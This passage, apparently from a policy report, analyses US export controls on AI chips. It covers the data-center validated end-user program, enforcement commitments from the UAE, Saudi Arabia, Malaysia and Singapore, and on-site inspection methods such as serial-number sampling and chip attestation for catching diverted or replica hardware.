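No data center is publicly known to have been approved. The list that BIS republished when it created the program contained only General VEU companies in China and India, and the only known changes since then are removals. BIS removed three companies in December 2024, as Friedman and O'Casey (2024) report in *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, and three more a year later. A secret approval is unlikely because exporters can use the program only for companies on the published list.

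BIS expected ten applications when it launched the program. It has not published how many it received or why none is known to have succeeded, so the explanations are mostly inferences from timing. Operators had only three and a half months to apply before the Diffusion Rule changed the program, and the government dropped that rule four months later. The uncertainty that Pillsbury describes gave operators a good reason to wait.

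The operators most likely to apply also had other ways to get chips. Microsoft, G42 and Humain got theirs under individual licenses. Operators in Southeast Asia mostly needed no license until November 2026, so they would have gained nothing by disclosing their customers and network design to four US departments. The ban on Chinese equipment may also have discouraged some operators, though there is no direct evidence of that.

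### Compared with individual licenses

The program's main attraction for an operator is speed. An operator that buys chips every quarter may need four or more licenses a year, and each can take three months or longer. According to BIS's *Validated End-User Program*, a page about the older version of the program, exporters can ship listed items to a validated end user as soon as an order arrives. The first approval could be slow, especially if the host government has not yet given its assurances, so an ordinary license may well be quicker for a single purchase.

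With individual licenses, BIS sees every order and the parties involved before the chips leave. What it learns afterwards depends on the conditions it attached, and chips from several suppliers may come under several licenses with different terms. Under the VEU program, BIS can't review each order before shipment, but it gets a report that lists all the chips received under the program in one inventory, along with the data center's customers.

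Advance approval also weakens BIS's leverage. Under a license requirement, BIS must agree before chips ship, but an operator with VEU status can keep receiving them unless BIS intervenes. An operator approved in January could receive 40,000 chips by the end of June, which might be all it wanted, before BIS received the first inventory in July. BIS could prevent this by setting a quantity limit in the approval letter and raising it after each satisfactory review. This would keep most of the advantage of releasing chips in tranches but slow deliveries somewhat.

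In one respect, losing VEU status is a stronger threat than losing a single license, because it ends the operator's standing permission with every supplier rather than stopping only one exporter's shipments.

BIS expected ten applications and counted them under an existing paperwork estimate of 29.4 minutes per submission, but nobody could write a cybersecurity plan, a supply-chain plan and a customer list in that time. Applying makes sense for a company that expects to buy chips for years, but much less for a small operator that wants 500. Advance approval also saves BIS work if ten thorough reviews replace hundreds of license applications and the agency has staff to read the reports that follow.

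Individual licenses are not always less demanding. Since January 2026, BIS has required license applicants for some chip sales to China to list remote users located in, or with parent companies in, China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. It could ask for the same list in a license for Malaysia.

### Drift after approval

One objection to vetting an operator only once is that the operator will change. Owners sell their shares, administrators leave, and a data center that opened with a national telecom company as its main customer may later serve mostly start-ups whose investors nobody has checked. The 2024 authorization has no expiry date that would force the committee to review the operator again.

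Defenders of the program can reply that the committee does look again, because BIS gets a report every six months, must be told promptly about material changes and can revoke the status at any time. This reply is convincing for changes that can be seen from outside the company, such as missing chips or a public sale of shares, but less convincing for hidden customers. The operator writes the reports, and if it has begun to serve a barred customer, it has a strong reason to leave that out. On-site reviews and independent records would have to reveal such customers.

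The older program offers some evidence on both points. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China, where the South Korean companies Samsung and SK hynix had large memory-chip factories. BIS first gave the two companies a waiver, then broadened their existing VEU status in October 2023. That change let Samsung's plant in Xi'an and SK hynix's in Wuxi receive nearly anything they needed to make memory chips, except the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuits.

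In August 2025, BIS announced that it would end the arrangement, which it called a loophole. BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed both companies' factories from the list, along with an Intel factory in Dalian. SK hynix had bought the Dalian factory from Intel earlier that year, as Export Compliance Daily (2025) noted from Intel's securities filing. The list was out of date even though the sale was public, which suggests that an approved-user list needs active maintenance even when companies are open about changes.

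The revocation took effect 120 days after publication, at the end of December 2025. BIS said it intended to license what the factories needed to keep running, but not what they would need to expand or upgrade their technology. Before the deadline, the United States granted Samsung and SK hynix annual licenses covering 2026. The machines already in the factories stayed and kept producing chips. The companies now have to renew their permission for future supplies each year instead of holding a standing one, which is close to the regular re-vetting that critics of one-time approval would want.

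BIS would have less power over a data center than over a chip factory. A chip factory needs a steady supply of spare parts and specialist maintenance, much of it from American companies, so a cutoff would start to hurt production fairly soon. An AI data center also needs replacement parts, and newer chips to remain competitive, but its operator can retire broken servers and run the rest for years. Four months' notice, which was reasonable for two companies from an allied country, would give a less friendly operator time to stock up. The regulation sets no minimum notice period, so BIS could act faster against an operator it suspected of diversion.

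## Securing commitments from the host government

An operator approved by BIS still answers to the police and courts of the country where its data center is located. If BIS suspects that chips have left a site in Malaysia, only the Malaysian authorities can enter the building by force, seize servers, search customs records or prosecute the people who moved the chips. The United States therefore seeks commitments from host governments as well as from buyers.

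The Megaspeed case in Singapore shows how a host government's powers differ from those of BIS. On June 24, 2025, BIS officials visited Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US authorities suspect of helping Chinese customers get Nvidia chips. The visit was voluntary, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The same day, Singapore's police interviewed Alice Huang, who had run the company, and impounded her passport under the country's Criminal Procedure Code. BIS could not have kept her in Singapore. The police also decided when she could leave, and returned her passport in February 2026 after finding too little evidence to charge her over suspected false declarations.

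### The United Arab Emirates

The United States has extended more trust to the UAE than to any other host discussed here, although G42 once worried US officials because it had used Huawei equipment and held stakes in Chinese technology companies. In December 2023, its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware because it had to choose between American and Chinese partners. By February 2024, it had sold its Chinese investments.

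Microsoft announced its $1.5 billion investment two months later, along with the binding assurance agreement. Brad Smith told Reuters in 2024 that Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London if G42 broke its commitments. Arbitration there spares Microsoft from suing a politically powerful company in an Emirati court. But Microsoft would have to bring the case against a company it partly owns, and financial penalties would not recover diverted chips.

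In May 2024, the two companies also announced a $1 billion project in Kenya that includes a data center and cloud services, according to The Washington Institute's *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf*. A promise from the UAE government does not bind the Kenyan government, so each new host country needs its own arrangement.

In May 2025, the US and Emirati governments announced a framework for cooperation on AI. The UAE committed to aligning its national security rules more closely with those of the United States and to preventing the diversion of American technology. It also promised to match its domestic investments in AI infrastructure with investments in the United States. No full text of the framework appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the UAE agreed to specific inspections or deadlines.

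Until July 2026, the UAE belonged to Country Group D:4, a list of countries that raise concerns about missile technology. BIS required licenses for AI chips going to countries on that list. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), a BIS rule of July 10, moved the UAE to Country Group A:5, which receives the most favorable treatment in the EAR. The move alone would have ended the chip license requirement for nearly every buyer in the country, so BIS added a separate provision to keep the requirement. Under that provision, a seller can skip the license only if the final recipient and all end users are approved.

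| Recipient in the UAE | Does the seller need a license for AI chips? |
| --- | --- |
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No |
| State-owned corporations and government contractors | Yes, unless BIS approves them separately |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No, until April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No |
| MGX, an Emirati investment company | Yes, but BIS intends to review applications favorably |
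| Other companies | Yes, unless BIS approves them |

The US rule giving the UAE favorable export treatment did not make advanced hardware license-free for the whole country, contrary to press reports, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*. Companies can apply to join the list of eligible companies, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide after consulting the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser. The rule also gives some recipients easier access to military items and satellites, but G42 and Core42 get only the chip exemption, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *Department of Commerce upgrades the UAE to favorable export control status*.

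BIS justifies the change mainly by the UAE's value as an ally. It cites decades of cooperation against Iran, the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner since 2024, and its "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the US military campaign against Iran. It also cites more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. On diversion, BIS calls the UAE a regional leader in controlling strategic trade and says it works closely with Emirati authorities, but it gives no figures for seizures, inspections or prosecutions.

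Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that help against Iran does not show that the UAE can keep a data center secure (*US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*, The Jerusalem Post, summarizing Wall Street Journal reporting). The military partnership is better evidence of the UAE's motive to keep chips from China, since a country that relies on the United States for its defense has a lot to lose by passing them on. But the government's motive does not stop a thief, a dishonest reseller or a customer hiding behind a shell company.

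Several checks remain:

- Approved recipients may still need a license because of who will use the chips or for what purpose, for example if an Entity List company is involved.
- G42 cannot pass the chips to an unapproved Emirati company without a license, and the exemption does not cover sending them abroad.
- Exporters must keep screening the parties and keeping records, as the law firm Skadden advises in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026).
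- BIS keeps an Export Control Officer, an official who works on export control abroad, in the UAE.

The rule itself does not require approved recipients to file inventory reports or admit inspectors to qualify for the chip exemption. Washington may have obtained such promises privately. BIS also left the addresses of G42 and Core42 blank in the published list, so outsiders cannot tell where the chips will be. BIS expects the whole rule to reduce license applications by about 50 a year, saving $950 in paperwork. Not all of those applications would have concerned chips, but each one that did would have given BIS a chance to attach conditions.

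Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president, controls G42. If G42 diverted chips, the Emirati officials investigating it might have to act against one of the most powerful people in their own government. The government's assurances about G42 are therefore not very independent of the company's own. Some members of Congress have also questioned financial ties between Tahnoon and President Trump, though the White House denies any conflict of interest.

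The expiry date restores some leverage, because G42 and Core42 must become US companies by April 6, 2027 or apply to BIS to keep their status. According to The Jerusalem Post, Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become an American company with mostly American investors. That could bring more of its assets and executives within reach of US courts, but Emirati police would still control access to its data centers in the UAE.

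For the UAE, approval means faster access to chips for a large AI industry. Varghese reports in *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips* that an Emirati minister, Saeed Al Hajeri, said the decision recognized the country's export-control framework. Emirati law requires permits for many sensitive goods, so the authorities have a legal basis for stopping some illicit shipments. The drawback is that the UAE depends more on Washington, since G42 has given up Chinese suppliers it might otherwise have used as a fallback. The UAE also still has extensive trade with China to protect.

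### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia also wants to become a center for AI, but the July rule did not give it the new status that the UAE received. The Saudi company Humain has instead gained access to chips through licensing. The United States has therefore made a narrower commitment to Saudi Arabia than to the UAE, and it would lose less if that commitment proved mistaken.

The Saudi government gains computing power and American partners for an economy that still depends heavily on oil. Following US demands could strain its relations with China, a major buyer of that oil. The Washington Institute warns that an overprotective US policy could drive Gulf states to the markets of America's adversaries. That risk gives the Saudis some bargaining power, but only if a rival can supply chips good enough to replace Nvidia's.

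No public evidence shows how Saudi courts would handle the diversion of an American AI chip.

### Malaysia

Malaysia is less strategically important to Washington than the Gulf states and has a much larger enforcement problem. In March 2025, Zafrul Aziz, then Malaysia's trade minister, said the United States had asked the country to monitor every incoming shipment of Nvidia chips. Fortune reported that Washington wanted to ensure that servers reached their data centers and did not "suddenly move to another ship".

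Four months later, Malaysia began requiring permits for the export, transshipment and transit of US-origin AI chips, with at least 30 days' notice to the authorities. The requirement rests on the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which lets officials control goods that are not on the ordinary control list if there is reason to suspect misuse. A trader who sends servers from Johor to China without a permit now breaks Malaysian law, so Malaysian officials can prosecute without having to enforce the EAR.

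The permit requirement doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents the same servers remotely while they stay in Johor. On November 12, 2026, the current trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said there were no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. If the company had bought chips for its own use in data centers, he said, "I cannot see what law that we need to use". AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that the government was considering a law to monitor data centers and wanted applicants to disclose the operator, the location and the number of chips. Those details would help Malaysia find missing hardware, but the law would do little about remote use unless it also covered customers.

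After BIS announced its new rule on November 16, Johari said data centers should comply with it and that Malaysia would inform all 117 approved projects. A Reuters story on AsiaOne reported that Malaysia was by then investigating Megaspeed's local unit. The quick change suggests that American pressure mattered, though the publicity around the case alone may have caused it.

A day before the rule took effect, Johari was still asking for details about licensing and about data center services for third parties, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Operators would most need those parts of the rule explained.

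He also said that Malaysia had received no evidence of illegal reexports and needed the names and shipping manifests before it could act: "We cannot simply accuse." Malaysia can offer to prosecute, but without proper records of chip customers it depends on the United States to find a suspect.

On November 24, after BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, Malaysia said the Malaysian Investment Development Authority would advise data centers not to host, lease space to or serve them (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). The advice is not legally binding, but an operator that wants the agency's help with its next project has a reason to follow it.

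Malaysia attracted RM123.5 billion of data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mustaffa (2026) in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*. The new rule threatens projects that rely on demand from Chinese AI companies. Compliance preserves access to American chips but loses some of these customers. According to Tan's article, 55 of the 117 approved data centers are operating. For the other 62, Malaysia could still demand information before the chips arrive, when the companies need its cooperation most.

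### Singapore

Singapore says it enforces only its own laws, not another country's unilateral export controls. But it expects companies to take such controls into account and does not condone using fraud to evade them. It can therefore act against many of the same people as the United States does, but for different offenses.

A buyer might tell a server supplier that the machines are for a data center in Malaysia while planning to send them to China. Singapore can prosecute that lie as fraud, even though it does not prosecute violations of the US export rule itself. Fortune reported that Singapore charged three men in early 2025 with misleading suppliers about the end users of servers in transactions worth about $390 million. By July 2026, Singapore had charged four people and four companies with offenses that included fraud over server purchases, each punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

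The United States can make Singapore's fraud law more useful by requiring sellers to obtain written statements about the end user. If a statement is false, the police then have grounds to investigate. But a fraud charge would be hard to bring against a buyer who discloses that a Chinese company will rent the chips, because that buyer has not lied.

Singapore's customs officers also see only a small part of the trade. Tham (2026) reports in *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* that Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's chip revenue in 2025, but only 1% of the chips were used there. Most of the rest never entered the country. Singapore can examine the companies that placed the orders, but it cannot seize servers that went straight to Malaysia. Its trade ministry and customs service issued advisories in April and June 2025 about foreign controls on chips and the need for accurate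 export permits, according to Gan's *Written reply to PQ on support measures for Singapore based firms*.

After the November rule, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore could facilitate American checks on companies there. A week later he went further, saying that the two governments were working out "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement" (Wong Pei Ting, 2026, *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*). Neither government has published terms. The mechanism could be valuable if it gives BIS a standing right to visit data centers, but it could also add little to the voluntary visits that Singapore already allows.

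The US government also has to cooperate with host governments. Singapore's police wanted records from Super Micro, an American server supplier, to trace servers after they reached Malaysia. The company gave limited cooperation, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs, and the US Justice Department and the FBI gave limited help despite repeated requests. The US government may have had reasons to withhold information, such as protecting its own investigation. But it is hard for it to blame a host for failing to prove diversion if it withholds records that might help.

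Singapore's officials say they want "trusted access" to American technology. In Ng's *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses* (2026), the digital minister, Josephine Teo, pointed to the leading AI companies that have set up in Singapore, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Singapore also signed the Pax Silica Declaration, a US-led statement on technology supply chains, though Ng's *S'pore signs US-led agreement on AI and tech supply chains* describes it as nonbinding.

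China is also one of Singapore's most important trading partners. When the government prosecutes lies told in Singapore, it can say it is protecting its own business environment and not joining an American campaign against China. That distinction helps Singapore diplomatically even when the practical result is the same.

### Responses from Indonesia and Thailand

*Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that Indonesia said it was reviewing the November rule and asking industry about its effects. Earlier in the year, Indonesian officials had raided the office of Megaspeed's local subsidiary as part of an inquiry the FBI had requested. A raid is more useful to Washington than a statement of support because American agents could not have carried it out themselves.

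Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country was prepared for the rule and would examine data centers more closely. She did not want Thailand to become a hub for sending American goods to China. Her comments suggest that Thailand is willing to cooperate, but they do not show what Thai officials could demand from an operator that refused.

### The sovereignty objection

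Host governments can fairly object that the United States is asking them to enforce a law they did not write. A data center in Johor may follow Malaysian law while serving a Chinese customer that the United States wants to exclude. If Malaysian police raided it just because BIS disapproved, the operator could reasonably object that it had committed no crime. A country that trades with both the United States and China may also expect trouble from China if it appears to take American orders. An opinion piece in The Straits Times, *Singapore did its part in this Nvidia chips controversy* (2026), describes states between the two powers as coming under growing scrutiny.

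The US government's answer, in effect, is that buying American chips is voluntary, so a country that wants them must accept conditions on their use and may lose access if it tolerates evasion. BIS can refuse a license for the next shipment without having any power over Malaysian police. Johari partly accepted this argument when he called the chips strategic assets and said the US rules would give investors clear direction.

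This works well for future sales but less well for chips that are already installed, particularly if the United States changes the rules after the operator has paid for the chips. It also does not create an offense under local law or give a prosecutor evidence. The practical solution is for the host government to pass its own law, such as one requiring operators to get a permit for reexports or disclose their customers. Its police can enforce that law without taking instructions from Washington.

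Washington can also reward cooperation. On December 1, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said he was "very impressed" with Singapore's response to the new rules, according to CNA's *US says Singapore can shape standard for 'trusted AI data centres'* (2026). The US also said Singapore could help shape a standard for trusted data centers, and a host may find it easier to defend a standard that it helped write.

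### What the commitments are worth

A host government's commitment is more reliable if it is written, public, and enforceable in local courts, and if the government has already acted on it.

| Host | Written | Public | Enforceable in local courts | Used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UAE | Yes, in the 2025 framework; G42 also has a contract with Microsoft | Only in outline | Partly, through Emirati trade law; the Microsoft contract relies on arbitration in London | G42 dropped Chinese suppliers, but no prosecution for diverting AI chips is publicly known |
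| Saudi Arabia | Humain has license conditions; the state's own promises are unclear | Only in outline | Unknown | No public example |
| Malaysia | Yes, in the permit requirement | Yes | Yes for unlicensed exports, but not clearly for remote use | Investigations, but no publicly known conviction |
| Singapore | Yes, in its fraud and customs laws; the mechanism with the US is unfinished | The laws are public | Yes for fraud and false declarations | Criminal charges and a BIS visit |

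The last test deserves the most weight. A government that has charged people and helped with an inspection has shown that it will act even at some disadvantage to itself, while a new promise may be broken in the first difficult case. Singapore's narrow commitment is therefore more valuable than its refusal to enforce US controls might suggest. The UAE has the most favorable legal status, but there is little public evidence that it would act against a powerful local company.

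Malaysia has a suitable export law but poor records, so its commitment is easier to improve than one that lacks political support. A register of chips and their owners would let Malaysian officials look for diversion without waiting for the US government to name a suspect. The register would not address customers who use the chips remotely from abroad.

The most useful commitments to add for the next large shipment would be written consent to inspections, access to customs records and a local penalty for lying about the end user.

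## Inspecting the hardware on site

When inspectors visit a data center, they compare the chips in the building with a list of the chips that should be there. BIS calls its visits end-use checks, which include pre-license checks on prospective buyers and post-shipment verifications to see whether the buyer still has the goods and uses them as declared.

Avellar and Grunewald describe the steps BIS or a private auditor could take to inspect AI chips. Suppose inspectors follow these steps at a Malaysian data center whose operator has declared 10,000 chips, installed in 1,250 servers with eight chips each.

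### Before the visit

Someone first has to pick this data center out of all the places that have received controlled goods. At BIS, specialists search shipping records, license files and intelligence reports for risky shipments. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement of Russia and Belarus Export Controls* (2026) found that they do much of this by hand. A senior BIS official compared the work to finding a needle in a haystack. One specialist searched transactions up to a year old, while another went back five years. None had made a formal risk assessment for their region.

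Inspections should be easier to target for AI chips than for the small electronic parts that Russia buys, because a 10,000-chip order is worth hundreds of millions of dollars and few companies place orders that large. BIS could start with recently founded buyers, sites that have never had a visit, and companies whose purchases look too large for their buildings.

Before an inspection, BIS normally notifies the host government, the company or both, and arranges the visit through the US embassy. The notice gives the operator time to find an escort and print the inventory, but a dishonest operator can also use it to fill empty racks. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) therefore recommends that inspections often take place at short notice and at random times.

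*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) points to nuclear treaties that allow a limited number of tightly structured visits to count specific hardware. Under such a treaty, the host state has already agreed to the visits, whereas BIS usually has to ask the host government for permission. A license condition can secure the operator's consent in advance, for example by requiring it to admit inspectors within 24 hours. The host government could also approve a list of named inspectors once a year so that each visit doesn't need a new permission.

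Before the visit, the operator sends its export license, end-use statement, rack map, shipping and receiving logs, and an inventory with serial numbers. The inspectors need a second list to check the inventory against, and BIS often lacks a good one. Its license applications and export filings record quantities and end users, but they cover everything ever shipped rather than what is on site today. Avellar and Grunewald note that the ordinary record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Only the Data Center VEU program does, and it has no publicly known members.

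If the filings add up to 12,000 chips and the operator declares 10,000, the other 2,000 could be broken, lawfully resold or in China. Inspectors can still learn something without checking serial numbers or opening servers. If a company bought about 10,000 chips but its only building has room for 2,000, they have good reason to investigate.

The operator also provides the names and credentials of everyone who will accompany the inspectors, and the inspectors check these details on arrival. The check matters because a guide who really works for a broker could steer the visit toward racks prepared in advance.

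### Sampling serial numbers

Checking all 10,000 chips would take a long time, and some of the servers would have to stop work while it happened. Inspectors can instead draw serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. If the operator has declared N chips, d of them are missing and the inspectors check n, then

chance of finding at least one gap ≈ 1 − (1 − d/N)^n.

Suppose 500 of the 10,000 chips are missing. A chip picked at random has a 95% chance of being present. The chance that all 59 chips picked are present is 0.95^59, or about 5%, so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of discovering that at least one is missing.

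| Chips missing out of 10,000 | Share missing | Random checks needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 20% | 14 |
| 500 | 5% | 59 |
| 100 | 1% | 299 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2,995 |

The formula slightly overstates the work because it allows for picking the same chip twice. This hardly matters in the first three rows, but the true figure in the last row is about 2,600.

For a given number of checks, the chance of detecting missing chips depends on the share missing, not the size of the site. At a data center with 100,000 chips, 59 checks would still probably reveal a 5% gap, but that gap would be 5,000 chips. If only 100 chips were missing, 299 checks would reveal the gap about a quarter of the time. To catch the loss of a fixed number of chips, inspectors must check more chips at larger sites.

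Inspectors should also spread their checks across servers. A thief is likely to take whole servers, so if one chip in a server is present, the other seven probably are too, and checking all eight reveals little more than checking one. Inspectors can split the checks over several visits, since 20 checks on each of three visits are about as good as 60 on one, provided any missing chips stay missing.

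A gap doesn't prove diversion, because chips fail and operators send them back for repair or replacement. But a legitimate replacement leaves a record with the manufacturer or server builder, which inspectors can request.

These calculations are correct only if the inspectors draw from a complete list and can recognize when a chip is missing. If the operator sells 500 chips and gives inspectors an inventory of the remaining 9,500, they will find every chip they ask for, however many they check. Inspectors therefore need the serial numbers that the manufacturer or exporter recorded at shipment.

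False labels are just as damaging. If the operator has replaced the 500 missing chips with replicas carrying the right serial numbers, inspectors who only read labels will not detect the swap. If inspectors can recognize a replica one time in ten, 59 checks give them about a 26% chance of detecting it, and they need about 598 checks to get back to 95%. A better test of each chip would help far more than a larger sample.

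### Confirming that the machines are real

US prosecutors say that people have already tried to deceive inspectors with replicas. A federal indictment filed in New York on March 17, 2026 and unsealed two days later charges three men with conspiring to send AI servers to China without a license (*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, 2026). They are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the server builder Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker.

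According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, three men arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to order about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. A logistics company allegedly repacked many of them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Over a few weeks in April and May 2025, the group allegedly diverted servers worth at least $510 million.

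Prosecutors say that the defendants set out thousands of non-working replicas in place of the real servers, first for an August 2025 audit by Super Micro's own compliance staff. The defendants then allegedly used some of the same replicas at a rented warehouse for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. In its announcement, the Justice Department called this an attempt to pass the inspection and did not say whether the inspectors were deceived. Avellar and Grunewald, citing the indictment, add that one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection.

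These are allegations, and the defendants are presumed innocent. Super Micro told Fortune (2026) that the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it was cooperating with the investigation.

If the allegations are true, Avellar and Grunewald think inspectors should check the identity of the people they meet, look for signs of tampering on labels and physically test whether equipment works. They also suggest screening chips by serial number first, then confirming their identity through attestation, a cryptographic proof. The inspector sends a chip a fresh challenge, and the chip computes an answer from a secret key that the manufacturer put inside it. A replica can't answer, even if its label is convincing, because it has no key.

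The inspector has to control the test setup, because a genuine chip in another country could supply the answer over a network. The safest test is on a server that the inspector has disconnected from everything else.

Servers boxed in a warehouse are hard to inspect because they have no power or cooling and cannot run attestation. An inspector who finds $100 million worth of AI servers in boxes should probably treat them as unverified and return once they are running. Idle chips are also suspicious, because they lose value every month and a company that wanted them for computing would hurry to install them.

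The case also makes the seller's records look less reliable. BIS would normally treat a server builder's files as an independent check on its customer. Here, a senior executive of the builder is accused of helping the customer mislead the builder's own compliance department. Serial numbers from Nvidia, the chip designer, would be harder for a customer and an executive working together to alter.

### The argument that racks are easy to count

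David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and crypto, argued in 2025 that verification was simple. Defending the chip deal with the UAE, he said that modern AI supercomputers are eight feet tall and weigh two tons, and that "an auditor can just visit the data center and count server racks". ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, quoted the statement in a critical article about the deal.

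Sacks made the same case at an Amazon conference in Washington that June, saying that racks "don't walk out doors" (Alper, 2025, *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled*). A month later he said inspectors could easily keep track of servers (The National, 2025). Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, also argued in August that the racks' weight makes smuggling much harder than people imagine (The National, 2026).

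The argument about size has merit. A full rack is too big to carry out in a suitcase, and an emptied hall would be easy to notice. Counting racks would catch a buyer that never installed its chips and had no decoys to show. It also works better at the sites Sacks was defending, a few huge campuses in the Gulf used largely by well-known American companies, than among dozens of smaller operators in Malaysia.

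But a rack is mostly a frame, and an eight-chip server is a fraction of the rack's size. ChinaTalk's article argued that someone could swap the chips for dummies and leave the racks in place. The Super Micro indictment, which came ten months after the UAE deal, alleges almost exactly that. A count alone would not detect the swap, even with thousands of replicas. If the alleged group moved half a billion dollars' worth of servers in a few weeks with help from an ordinary logistics company, weight doesn't seem to have been much of an obstacle to shipping either.

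Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that public allegations of diverted or missing chips added up to the equivalent of almost 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025. The H100 is the Nvidia chip that was the standard for AI training before Blackwell. The total equals a quarter of the computing power that China is estimated to have imported legally or made itself. Most of the allegations have not been proven in court, and Epoch AI treats the total as neither an upper nor a lower bound. Even if only a tenth of it is real, people have moved tens of thousands of chips despite the size of the hardware.

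### Recording and reporting

Inspectors should photograph the equipment they check, with the time and location embedded in each image, and save screenshots of the matching inventory records. Their report then lists the serial numbers they verified, any discrepancies, the operator's explanations and what should happen next. Avellar and Grunewald propose storing all of this in a central BIS database. A photograph of a serial number becomes valuable if the same number turns up in a server in Shenzhen a year later.

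Under the current system, the officer writes a trip report and recommends one of three ratings. "Favorable" means the end user complies with the license and the regulations. "Unfavorable" means there are signs of a violation. "Unverified" means the officer couldn't finish the check, perhaps because the company refused access or had no office at its stated address. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, officers made 676 checks relating mainly to Russia and Belarus, and BIS rated 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified.

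A supervisor makes the final decision on the rating, often without seeing the evidence. The Office of Inspector General reviewed 157 checks and found that 111 had no shipping records or other supporting evidence in BIS's case system. Specialists later produced documents for 79 of them. For seven, they could find nothing, not even the trip report. A favorable rating based on such a file is weak evidence that anyone looked inside a server.

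BIS approved 642 post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong between fiscal years 2020 and 2024. The Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found 99 of them still open, including 23 that nobody had carried out. Most of the other 76 were complete, but specialists had not rated them or submitted them for closure, and half had been open for more than a year. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the audit, partly because their software can't send reminders. BIS accepted both of the auditors' recommendations on supervision.

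Neither audit covered AI data centers in Southeast Asia or the Gulf, but the same bureau would inspect them. Careful sampling at a site in Johor would be wasted if no one read the results for a year.

### Cameras, walkthroughs and return requests

Sending people abroad is expensive, so Avellar and Grunewald also consider ways to check chips from a distance. They rate each method by how hard it would be to evade for three kinds of adversary: state-backed organizations, businesses that buy through shell companies, and brokers set up to sell to barred customers. A method rated "high" would be hard for all three to evade. A sophisticated adversary could get around a "medium" method, and an adversary with moderate resources could defeat a "low" method on its own.

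| Method | What the inspector relies on | Effectiveness | Access needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On-site inspection | Direct observation and tests | High | Invasive |
| Fixed cameras | Video from installed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Directed walkthrough | Live video from a camera that staff carry | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Return request | The chip itself, delivered to a US office | High | Relatively invasive |
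| Document tracing | Invoices, shipping papers and warehouse records | Low | Not invasive |

The high rating for on-site inspection only makes sense if inspectors test the hardware, since a broker with replicas could fool inspectors who only read labels.

Fixed cameras have a long history in arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses cameras in tamper-indicating housings to watch nuclear material, and UN inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands. In a data center, each camera would sign its footage with a cryptographic key stored in its hardware and would always be in view of another camera. It would then be hard for an operator to remove a rack undetected without faking the video. Avellar and Grunewald consider AI-generated video a serious threat, so they suggest adding laser scanners that detect movement around the equipment.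 The operator would then have to fool two kinds of sensor at once.

Cameras are better at showing that hardware has not changed than at identifying it, so it would make sense to install them right after a physical inspection has confirmed that the chips are genuine. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say that surveillance cameras recorded some of the replicas being prepared, so ordinary footage can also help investigators afterwards if they can obtain it.

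In a directed walkthrough, a data center employee carries a camera and follows instructions from an auditor elsewhere. The auditor might ask to see the third rack on the left, then have a particular server opened, then ask the employee to hold up a code the auditor has just invented. Unpredictable requests make it harder to use recorded or synthetic video. The method is cheap and needs no installation, but the auditor sees only what the camera sees and can't touch anything, so a good replica would be much more likely to fool the auditor than to fool an inspector who could handle it.

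In a return request, BIS picks serial numbers at random from a registry and tells the operator to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours, using a carrier such as DHL or FedEx. Staff there examine the chips and send them back. A late or missing chip leads to an investigation. Keeping the delivery within the host country avoids a conflict with Malaysia's export permits, which require 30 days' notice.

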